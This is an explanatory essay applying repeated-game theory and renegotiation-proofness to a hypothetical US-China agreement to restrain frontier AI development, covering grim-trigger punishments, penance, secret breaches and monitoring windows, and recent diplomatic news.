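# Is the threat to resume the AI race credible? Renegotiation-proofness and the punishment of breaches of AI restraint

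## What is being threatened, and why might a cheater not believe it?

An agreement on AI restraint is a promise between states to keep frontier AI development, the building of the most capable models, below a limit that each would exceed if it acted alone. No court or police force could make a great power keep this promise, so each party would keep it only as long as it expected a breach (development beyond the limit, whether open or secret) to do it more harm than good. The most obvious way for the other party to punish a breach is to resume racing, which means developing AI at full speed without regard to the limit. Game theorists have long worried about this kind of threat. Racing hurts both parties, so after a breach both may prefer to drop the punishment and carry on as before. This joint decision is called renegotiation.

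Suppose two states have paused all frontier training runs. Two years in, analysts in one state notice that a data centre in the other, registered as a weather-modelling site, draws several times the power that weather models need. An engineer who worked there defects and confirms that it houses a training run. The government that kept the agreement (the victim, from here on) announced when it signed that it would answer any breach by restarting its own training at full speed, and it must now decide whether to do so.

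The wronged state signed because it thought a race would push both states to skimp on testing and deploy systems that nobody could control. The hidden run has not made that any less likely, and racing will not undo the hidden run. The violator keeps its extra progress and would be happy to stop there. It blames an overzealous ministry, offers to close the site and perhaps lets in a few inspectors. Many governments would choose a patched-up pause over a dangerous race.

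The violator could have foreseen all of this before it started cheating. If it expected the pause to be restored as soon as it was caught, the threat to resume the race gave it no reason to comply.

Another reason for doubt is that the states with a reason to sign are the ones that fear the race, and that fear makes them reluctant to resume it. A state that thought racing was safe would readily carry out the threat, but it would have had little reason to sign. But a state can fear a race and still fear falling behind more. Putting numbers on the outcomes helps show when each fear is stronger.

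### One year of the game

Four letters stand for the payoffs a party can get in a single period, such as a year. C is its payoff when both restrain, T when it races alone, R when both race, and S when it restrains while the other races. In the running example, C = 2, T = 3, R = 0 and S = −1. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
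|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Nobody has measured these values, and most of what follows depends more on their order (T > C > R > S) than on their size. That order makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraining. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by restraining. So A races either way, as does B, and both get 0 when they could have had 2 by both restraining.

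### What the threat can do on paper

When the two states face each other year after year, each can base its actions this year on what the other did last year. How much this helps sustain restraint depends on how much each state cares about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 next year is worth 1.8 today, and a payoff of 2 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

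The value of δ depends on both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next period on the same terms. A government that weights next year at 0.95 but sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the contest ends for good has a δ of about 0.86. If it thinks AI development will be decided within a year or two, its δ could be very low however patient its leaders are.

Grim trigger is the harshest way to make this year's conduct depend on last year's. A party playing this strategy shows restraint until the first breach, then races forever. The economist James Friedman used the idea in a 1971 paper on repeated games. Grim trigger deters a breach if a party does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, given that the other party plays grim trigger.

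Keeping the agreement brings C every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings T once and then R in every later period, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is the better choice when

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the running example that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from a breach, and the bottom is the drop from racing alone to racing against a rival. A party with δ = 0.9 gets 20 from keeping the agreement and 3 from breaking it. Even a party that values next year half as much as this year should keep the agreement.

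In theory, then, the threat works very well. In practice, a single false alarm (evidence of a breach when none occurred) would restart the race for good. Grim trigger has done poorly in computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and errors in the signals made it do worse. The deeper problem, even without errors, is that perhaps no one would carry out the punishment.

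### One party at a time

Game theory has a standard test for empty threats, which goes back to the German economist Reinhard Selten in 1965. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history of play, neither party would gain by departing from it alone. The parties must therefore have reason to do what their strategies prescribe both along the path they expect to follow and in situations they hope never to reach, such as after a breach.

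By this standard, grim trigger makes the threat credible. Before any breach, neither party gains by racing as long as δ is at least 1/3, as calculated above. After a breach, each expects the other to race forever. A victim that held back alone would get −1 instead of 0 that year and gain nothing later, because the violator would keep racing whatever the victim did. The victim therefore does better to carry out the threat.

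The test doesn't account for the two governments' ability to negotiate after a breach. It shows that the victim would not choose to restrain itself while the violator races, but it doesn't cover whether both would prefer to restrain themselves together. With δ = 0.9, the race that grim trigger prescribes is worth 0 to each government from the year after the breach onward, while a return to the agreement is worth 20 to each, so only great anger or very poor diplomacy would keep them from returning to it.

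Suppose the would-be violator expects this before it cheats. Cheating gives it 3 in the year of the breach and 2 in every later year, compared with 2 every year if it complies, so it gains T − C = 1 whatever δ is. Patience made grim trigger a deterrent, but it no longer helps, because the party's payoffs in later years are the same whether or not it cheats.

This argument does not show that the victim will always forgive. If it forgave every breach, the violator would cheat every year and the victim would get −1 a year, which is worse than the 0 it gets from racing, so no victim should forgive indefinitely. And if restraint would collapse again after each act of forgiveness, the pause that the parties return to isn't worth 20 to anyone, and forgiving loses its appeal. Forgiveness is therefore tempting only if something makes the renewed agreement hold. The next section uses formal theory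 to work out which punishments can do that when the parties are free to renegotiate.

### Three different failures

People who doubt the threat to race often have different things in mind, and a remedy for one doubt may do nothing for another.

The victim may be unwilling to race even if the violator keeps racing, which happens when R is lower than S. Suppose two reckless programmes are so much more dangerous than one that mutual racing is worth −2, while S stays at −1. A victim facing a racing rival then does better to hold back and fall behind. Grim trigger is no longer subgame-perfect, so the threat fails Selten's test even without renegotiation. The required discount factor still drops from 1/3 to 1/5, because a worse punishment deters more if someone would inflict it, and the formula assumes that someone would. Whether R is below S for AI depends on the technology and on what governments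 believe, and reasonable people disagree about it.

In the running example, the victim would race against a racing rival, since racing gets it 0 and holding back gets it −1. The threat still fails because both parties would agree to drop it, and the victim would do better under that agreement than by racing. The debate over renegotiation centres on this failure. Making the victim tougher or better armed doesn't obviously fix it, because the victim is already willing to race.

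The threat may also be sincere but carried out too late to matter. The grim trigger calculation assumed that the victim discovers a breach after one period. If a breach stays hidden for n periods, the violator collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition for restraint becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3. For a breach that takes three years to discover, δ must be at least 0.69, and for five years at least 0.80. A patient government could still meet those thresholds. It would be more worrying if, while the breach was hidden, the violator gained a lead that the victim could never close. Racing would then no longer reduce the violator's payoff from T to R, and no discount factor would be high enough to sustain restraint. Preventing this would require faster detection or a limit low enough that one breach can't decide the contest, and a firmer resolve to punish wouldn't help.

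Real cases will mix these. The government in the example might at the same time dread the race, have a tempting offer and suspect that it has already lost.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two leading AI powers have no agreement that restrains development, so all of this concerns a possible one. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House prefers to call "super intelligence", and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic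 rules requiring companies to report such incidents. The likely trigger he had in mind was an AI agent breaking into systems in either country, which is very different from an accusation of secret training. Still, a working channel would be useful for forgiving a breach as well as for reporting an accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. No written statement from the talks included the understanding. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under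 human control but named no limits on military systems. It also described a narrower agreement from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that by late November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. There are few other signs that the two countries will limit AI development, though the guardrails could in principle grow into such limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying in the same week that American labs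 must keep their lead and that there was "no turning back". The Commerce Department had also just tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Washington says Beijing has not kept its promise under the truce to ease supplies of rare earths, metals that much of the electronics industry depends on, but the truce is still in force.

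## What makes a punishment survive renegotiation?

Grim trigger passes Selten's test but fails once the two governments can talk, since both would rather have 2 a year from restraint than 0 from racing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example and pointed out an inconsistency in the usual argument for grim trigger. The parties restrain themselves because they believe restraint can last. If they believe that, a single breach gives them little reason to give up on it, so they will go back to restraint instead of racing. But restraint could last because they feared that a breach would start a race, and this reasoning implies that it won't.

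The same thing happens in the two-round game that Ray (2006) uses to introduce the subject in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. The game has a good equilibrium worth 3 to each player and a bad one worth 1. The players can also get 4 each, but either could then cheat and get 5. So they agree to aim for 4 in the first round, then play the good equilibrium if nobody cheated and the bad one if somebody did. A cheater gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, which deters anyone with a δ above 1/2.

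If the players can talk between the rounds, they will play the good equilibrium even after one of them has cheated, because neither wants to get 1 instead of 3 over something that has already happened. Cheating then goes unpunished, so the players can't get 4 each in the first round. They would be better off if they couldn't talk again after that round.

### Comparing continuations

A pair of strategies specifies what the parties do after every possible history, and a continuation is what it specifies from some point onward. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both parties than another. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same definition, also in 1989, and called it internal consistency.

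Continuations are easiest to compare by their average payoffs, the discounted sums multiplied by (1 − δ), so that 2 a year forever averages 2. Grim trigger has one continuation in which both parties restrain, worth (2, 2), and one in which both race, worth (0, 0). Both prefer the first, so grim trigger isn't weakly renegotiation-proof. A punishment worth 0.5 to the violator and 2.5 to the victim would survive renegotiation, because the victim would reject an offer to return to (2, 2).

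Under this definition, the parties' actions can still depend on past behavior. Otherwise no threat could work, since a breach is always in the past by the time anyone responds to it. In Farrell and Maskin's view, past behavior can determine which of several continuations the parties follow as long as they disagree about which is best, but it can't keep them in one that both want to leave.

### Two conditions on a punishment

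Farrell and Maskin also worked out which agreements such punishments can protect. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs from the agreement, each higher than what a party could secure on its own (0 in the running example). Let a¹ be a pair of actions, one for each party, that they use to punish party 1. Write c₁(a¹) for the most that party 1 could get in a year by responding as it likes to party 2's half of a¹, and g₂(a¹) for what party 2 gets when both do as a¹ prescribes. If the parties are patient enough, the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof when some a¹ satisfies

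c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂,

and some a² does the same with the roles reversed.

The first inequality means that the most a violator could get by resisting its punishment is less than it got under the agreement. Resistance has to be taken into account because nobody can force a violator to go along with its own punishment. The second inequality means that the victim does at least as well during the punishment as it did under the agreement, so it has nothing to gain from forgiving the violator and ending the punishment early.

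The parties play a¹ for a set number of years and then restore the agreement. If the violator resists, the count starts again. The punishment has to last long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but not so long that the violator would rather resist forever than serve it out.

In the running example, the agreement is worth 2 to each party, and the parties have four options in a year of punishment.

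| During the punishment | Most the violator could get (must be below 2) | What the victim gets (must be at least 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 2 |
| Violator races, victim restrains | 3 | −1 |
| Violator restrains, victim races | 0 | 3 |

Mutual racing hurts the violator enough but also hurts the victim. Only the punishment in the last row meets both conditions. The violator holds back while the victim races, then both return to restraint. This is a form of penance, described in detail in a later section.

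Farrell and Maskin proved that the conditions are very nearly necessary as well (the < in the first becomes ≤). If the victim also got less than under the agreement in the continuation that is worst for the violator, both would prefer to return to the agreement, and the equilibrium would not be weakly renegotiation-proof. So when the violator is punished, the victim must get at least as much as under the agreement.

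The theorem is about very patient parties, but Eric van Damme showed that in the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation-proof punishments can sustain cooperation at exactly the same discount factors as ordinary subgame-perfect ones. In the running example, that means any δ of at least 1/3. The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favorable in this respect, because the victim can hold the violator to 0 while getting 3 itself. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledged that van Damme's result contradicted a claim in early versions of their notes.

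The original proof contained a mistake. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, gave a counterexample to one step and a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. An earlier working paper, Günther (2017), *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, had traced the mistake to agreements whose payoffs no single pair of actions can produce. Farrell and Maskin had assumed that the parties could reach certain payoffs by randomising separately, when they would have needed to coordinate. Günther still thought at that point that the original conditions were sufficient. Mutual restraint is a single pair of actions repeated every year, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

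### What if the victim is the cautious one?

The last row of the table meets both conditions only because the victim values racing alone at least as much as mutual restraint. A government that signed because it feared its own unrestrained development as well as its rival's may value racing alone less. If racing alone is worth only 1.5 to the victim but still 3 to the violator, no row meets both conditions. Because the conditions are nearly necessary, mutual restraint then can't be weakly renegotiation-proof, however patient the parties are, unless the punishment can include something the victim wants, such as a payment.

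Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both. "Almost every" means that the exceptions disappear if the payoffs change slightly. One exception is rock-paper-scissors where both players get nothing for a tie. Whatever the players do to punish one of them, that player can get at least as much as the punisher, and the only equilibrium that survives renegotiation is to play the one-shot equilibrium forever.

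The efficient agreement that survives renegotiation may not be the one the parties intended. When the victim of a breach is the cautious party, permanent mutual restraint does not survive. An agreement that lets the reckless party race alone slightly more than one year in six would survive, if both parties are patient enough. The cautious party's payoff then averages a little under 1.5 a year, so it no longer loses anything by racing alone to punish a breach. In this example, the freedom to renegotiate favours the party that is less worried about the danger.

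An agreement that is too lopsided cannot survive renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin studied pairs of firms that collude to share a monopoly's profit. When the firms compete by choosing quantities, the collusion can survive only if each firm gets more than a ninth of the profit, and when they compete on price, each needs almost a third. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose, and a punishment would have to push it below that share without costing the other firm anything.

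### The agreement next door

The main objection to weak renegotiation-proofness is that it compares the continuations of one equilibrium only with each other. Suppose two states race every year whatever happens. This is subgame-perfect, and every continuation is the same, so none is better than another. Permanent mutual racing is therefore weakly renegotiation-proof, even though both states would be better off with restraint and could protect it with a penance. It's hard to believe that two governments free to negotiate would keep racing just because their current strategies include nothing better.

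Farrell and Maskin knew this, which is why they called the concept weak. They call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and none of its continuations is strictly worse for both parties than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For patient parties in the running example, this sensibly rules out permanent racing but allows restraint backed by penance. The penance yields (−1, 3) for a while and then (2, 2), and for any mixture of the two, no feasible outcome is better for both parties.

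In other games, strong renegotiation-proofness can be too strict. Sometimes no equilibrium satisfies it, as with the firms that compete on price when they are patient. It can also rule out an equilibrium because a better one exists, even if the better one is not itself credible. Bernheim and Ray tried to avoid these problems by letting parties resist a tempting alternative if some part of it is worse than something they already have. Some set of equilibria always meets their requirement, but the set can be odd. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for some intermediate discount factors, it contains only equilibria in which behaviour cycles.

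Ray thinks weak renegotiation-proofness is suspect even without looking at outside alternatives. Suppose both parties believe that a set of continuations describes how they will behave from tomorrow on. Each then fears the continuation it likes least, and that fear may be enough to support a much better outcome today. If both prefer the resulting path to some continuation in the set, they would renegotiate away from that continuation, which contradicts the belief they started with.

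### What becomes of an offer to forgive?

So far we have assumed that the parties drop a punishment whenever both would rather do so, and that a breach doesn't change what either believes about the other's promises. Several economists disagree about what happens after a breach, and about whether a punishment that harms both parties can survive.

Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, argued that what the parties find credible must depend on what has happened and perhaps on the agreement that was in force. In his theory, the parties won't switch to an agreement if it would be open to the same switch later. Suppose two states have agreed to answer any breach with one year of racing and then return to restraint. After a breach, both would like to skip the year and start afresh. But the fresh start would also require a year of racing after the next breach, and they would want to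 skip that year too. In Pearce's theory, the states therefore reject the fresh start and race for the year, even though it hurts them both.

This one-year race would fail weak renegotiation-proofness for the same reason grim trigger does. Pearce's approach still rules out grim trigger, because parties facing a permanent race could switch to one year of racing followed by restraint. Both would be better off under that plan, and they would never both want to restart it.

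Pearce returned to renegotiation with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (1993). His approach allows punishments that hurt both sides, but the parties may still lack a punishment harsh enough to sustain full cooperation. According to Farrell and Maskin, Pearce showed that the resulting loss disappears as the parties become more patient.

A victim might also refuse to forgive because it no longer trusts the violator. *Reneging and Renegotiating* (Rabin 1991) models this distrust. If a player cheats early in the game, the others are likely to distrust its later promises not to cheat. A victim that expects to be cheated again is better off racing, so it will reject any offer from the violator.

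Rabin found that in some games distrust allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes even when the players are extremely patient. We can't tell from this abstract result whether distrust would help or hurt an AI agreement. Distrust makes a threat to race more believable, but a penance also depends on promises. If the violator restrains itself for a year while the victim races, the violator has to believe that the victim will stop afterwards, and the victim has to believe that the violator is holding back.

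Farrell and Maskin's survey of the field describes two other proposals in which the original agreement still has force after renegotiation. In one, Peter DeMarzo assumed that either party can insist at any time on returning to it. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

In Geir Asheim's version of renegotiation-proofness, a violator may prefer to take its punishment because it foresees that the victim could exploit an offer to forgive. If the parties called off a punishment that would have hurt them both and went back to cooperating, the victim could then cheat, which would hurt the violator more than the punishment would have, and insist on restoring the original agreement. The victim would face no penalty, because neither party would have been doing what the punishment required of it, and the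 agreement provides no penalty when both depart from it at once.

*Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) treats bargaining most explicitly, by making proposals part of the game. At the end of each period, one party may get a chance to propose a new plan. If the other accepts and the plan is an equilibrium, it takes effect. This raises the question of what happens if the other party refuses, which the earlier definitions do not cover.

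Suppose the two states are in a punishment worth 0.5 on average to each, and the violator can propose a return to restraint, worth 2 to each. The victim would normally accept. But if both expect a refusal to lead to a continuation worth 2.5 to the victim and 0.4 to the violator, the victim would refuse, so the violator never makes the offer. The punishment continues even though both states would prefer restraint. Safronov and Strulovici conclude that weak renegotiation-proofness wrongly excludes equilibria like this one.

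They also worked out what patient parties can sustain when they have frequent chances to make proposals. Each party must get more than it could secure alone and more than it would get in the other party's favourite outcome. In the running example, a party can secure 0 alone and gets −1 in its rival's favourite outcome, where only the rival races. Renegotiation therefore rules out hardly anything, and even a punishment that leaves both parties barely above 0 could survive. If mutual restraint were both parties' favourite outcome, no punishment would survive, but they wouldn't need one.

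Governments seem unlikely to behave as this answer requires. A government that offered to end a dangerous race would have to expect the offer to leave it worse off. The reward for refusing such an offer is also hard to arrange. In the running example, the victim can average more than 2 only if the violator sometimes holds back while the victim races, which is penance again. If the violator would accept that after a failed offer, the victim could have demanded it straight after the breach.

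Safronov and Strulovici argue that the parties may not be able to simply agree to forget these conventions, because a plea to forget them is itself a proposal, and the other party can gain by refusing it, as with other proposals. They compare this to bribery, where someone who turns down a bribe and exposes it may earn a reward.

### How much trust does forgiveness take?

These accounts start from different assumptions about what the parties believe when they renegotiate after a breach, so we can't settle mathematically which is right. A later section describes experiments that give some idea of how people behave. But a simple calculation shows how much the beliefs matter.

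Suppose the victim thinks there is a probability q that a renewed agreement would last for good. Otherwise the violator cheats again at once, the victim gets −1 that year, and both race forever after. With δ = 0.9, forgiving is worth 20q − (1 − q), or 21q − 1, and racing forever is worth 0. The victim therefore does better to forgive if q is above 1/21, or about 5%. Even at δ = 1/3, the lowest value at which grim trigger deters anyone, it should forgive if q is above 25%. So a patient victim would choose a permanent race only if it were almost certain that the violator would cheat again.

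The answer changes if the victim thinks punishing the violator would make the next agreement more reliable. Suppose it expects one year of racing to deter the violator from any further breach. That year followed by lasting restraint is worth 18, so the victim should forgive immediately only if q is above 19/21, or about 90%. The violator's best chance of avoiding the race is therefore to persuade the victim that the breach was a one-off, as the government with the hidden data centre tried to do by blaming an overzealous ministry.

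## Would a state that caught its rival cheating prefer to race?

In the running example, mutual racing is worth 0 to each state. That number combines the expense of competing with the danger of what the race might produce. Separating them is useful because the two states share the danger. An AI system that escaped control would hurt the state that held back as well as the state that built it.

Let d₁ be each state's expected loss when only one of them races, and d₂ its expected loss when both do. Racing alone is then worth 3 − d₁, restraining alone is worth −1 − d₁, and mutual racing is worth −d₂. Mutual restraint is still worth 2.

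| How dangerous is racing? | d₁ | d₂ | Racing alone (T) | Both racing (R) | Restraining alone (S) | Does cheating tempt? | Does racing back pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Much worse with two racers | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Yes | No |
| Bad even with one racer | 1.2 | 2 | 1.8 | −2 | −2.2 | No | Yes |

A state gains by cheating when 3 − d₁ is more than 2, that is, when d₁ is less than 1. If the violator intends to keep racing, the victim gets −d₂ by racing back and −1 − d₁ by holding back, so it should race back when d₂ − d₁ is less than 1. Even a government that is terrified of a race can therefore have good reason to join one, because it can't remove the danger from the violator's programme and its choice depends only on how much danger it would add by racing too.

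The threat fails in the middle row because R is below S. The violator then doesn't need to apologise or bargain, since it can keep racing and the victim will put up with it.

In the bottom row, two racers are just as dangerous, but one racer alone creates more than half of that danger. The victim would race in response, because its own programme would add only 0.8 to the danger. But the threat is unnecessary there, because cheating is worth less than complying even if it goes unpunished.

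That leaves the top row, where the threat is both needed and credible as long as the parties can't renegotiate. The added danger makes renegotiation more tempting. With δ = 0.9, a permanent race is now worth −10 to each state, while a restored agreement is still worth 20. Suppose, as before, that a renewed agreement either lasts for good or collapses after one more year of cheating. The victim then does better to forgive if it thinks the agreement has more than about a 2% chance of lasting. Without the added danger, the threshold was about 5%.

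So the answer depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds. Economists and philosophers who model AI races make very different assumptions about this, often without pointing them out.

### If only the leader's system is dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow with the gap. Otherwise there is no risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

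Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Restraint here means "pacing", or developing at speed g, the same speed as safety.

Whether pacing can last depends on what the authors call the effective hazard. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make a race starting level with safety as bad as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. They compare it with two cutoffs:

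(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. The upper cutoff is what a leading firm gives up when it slows down and its rival's speed doesn't change. It is larger because the rival's continued progress reduces the leader's profit.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms have nothing to agree on, because they do better when both race than when both pace. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but a permanent race is not, because a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does. These results apply to firms that base their decisions only on current capabilities and safety, not on what either firm did earlier.

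In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, the discount rate is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Pacing forever from a level start is worth 0.40 to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 0.345. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival is committed to racing, it gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. So a race can continue even though both firms would be better off without it.

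Fudenberg and Koh also studied grim trigger, for a wider class of profit functions. They assumed that the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, so each firm would carry out the threat to race. They proved that permanent pacing can be an equilibrium only if both firms always value it at least as much as a permanent race. If this condition holds, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing.

They don't take up renegotiation, but their condition implies that, unless a firm is exactly indifferent, the threat to race can protect pacing only where both firms prefer pacing to racing. Both would therefore also gain by calling the race off. In the example, each firm would gain about 16% by stopping a race that had just begun. Grim trigger is open to renegotiation here for the same reason as in the simpler game.

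The temptation to forgive may not last. A race carries the firms further ahead of safety, and to return to pacing they must stop and wait for safety to catch up, while the risk continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that for two equally capable firms, waiting is better than racing only until this gap reaches a certain size, after which racing is better. An offer to forgive is therefore most attractive soon after the breach.

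The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a victim that has fallen behind can race without adding danger until it catches up. In the running example, this means d₂ equals d₁, so the victim always has reason to race back. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races to catch up, and if the gap is small enough, the leader slows or stops to let it, which the next section treats as a form of compensation. With the original profit function, this arrangement sustains pacing under exactly the same conditions as grim trigger, so threatening an endless race doesn't make pacing easier to sustain.

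I would be cautious about applying this to states. The model omits the possibilities that a second government racing to catch up may have its own accidents and that its rival may respond by testing less. On the other hand, a disaster in the model costs a firm only its future profits. A government would presumably care about much more than that, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

### How long can a breach stay hidden?

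So far, each firm could see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also analyze the case where a developer keeps a model internal for a time L before deploying it, and the rival sees it only then. A firm that races in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g), and if the rival races in response, it never catches up.

When the risk stays between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if L is below a limit, which rises steeply with the hazard. With the numbers above, the limit is about seven times as high at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. When racing is less dangerous, a firm gains more by cheating, so its rival has to find out sooner. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if its rival never responded.

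### A victim that adds to the risk by restarting

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two states that have paused frontier development, with one ahead of the other, and assumes that a second racer adds to the danger. Each state values survival at 1 and sole control of the outcome at a further 4. They split control equally if both race or both hold back. A catastrophe destroys both values, and its probability is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

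In this notation, C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. For example, a state in a two-sided race has a 60% chance of surviving with half of the control, an outcome worth 3. Racing reduces its expected value by 0.8, so R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

After catching the violator in time, the victim should restart if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe with one and two racers, Z is the value of control, χ is the victim's share of it in a race, Y is the value of survival, and c and d are the costs of racing and pausing. The left side is the control the victim wins back, multiplied by its chance of surviving to use it. The right side is the extra cost of racing plus the extra risk to survival. In Gan's example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the victim restarts the race.

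Gan picked these values for illustration, and no evidence supports the ones for control and survival. If p₂ rises and everything else stays the same, the victim is indifferent between restarting the race and falling behind when 2(1 − p₂) = 0.4 + p₂, or when p₂ is about 53%. Above that, it would rather fall behind. Yet cheating would still tempt a state that expected no response, as long as p₁ was below 34%. A government that put the risk at 20% with one racer and 60% with two would therefore need to deter its rival from cheating but have no credible threat to do so.

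Some forecasters have given estimates in that range. Gan based part of his simulation on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development by the leading country alone carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. In the simulation, the risk is 80% if both countries race from the start, compared with 2.3% if both keep a 36-month pause. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months, but until then something else would have to deter breaches.

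In a milder scenario, where a two-sided race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But avoiding the race is worth less to the two states, so at Gan's baseline monitoring cost they would stop paying for enough monitoring within days.

### The shrinking response window

A state willing to race must still discover its rival's breach in time to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. About four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution fades as the gap closes. The 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover a secret advance and restart before the follower overtakes it.

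During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can use more computing power and so catches up faster, even though the gap between the countries' best models hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detections per month needed to deter | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring |
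|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The third column is the rate at which monitors would find a secret programme if there were one. At the start, a rate of one detection every 31 months is enough. That gives only a 32% chance of catching a violator within the window, but the race that would follow is bad enough to deter cheating. As the window shrinks, the required rate rises, and so does the cost. By month 18.9, each state would do just as well in a race, which is worth 1.0.

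More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with the same computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the two states couldn't sustain an agreement even at the start, though they could if monitoring cost half as much. In the main example, halving the cost extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8. At the baseline cost, that agreement lasts until about month 25 if the two sides also agree to do the same amount of safety research and can check it.

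These dates depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. Gan points out that in his simulation, if the leader paused for the full 36 months while the follower raced, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The window therefore matters most if a state can use a temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling its rival's programme.

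### What the victim isn't allowed to choose

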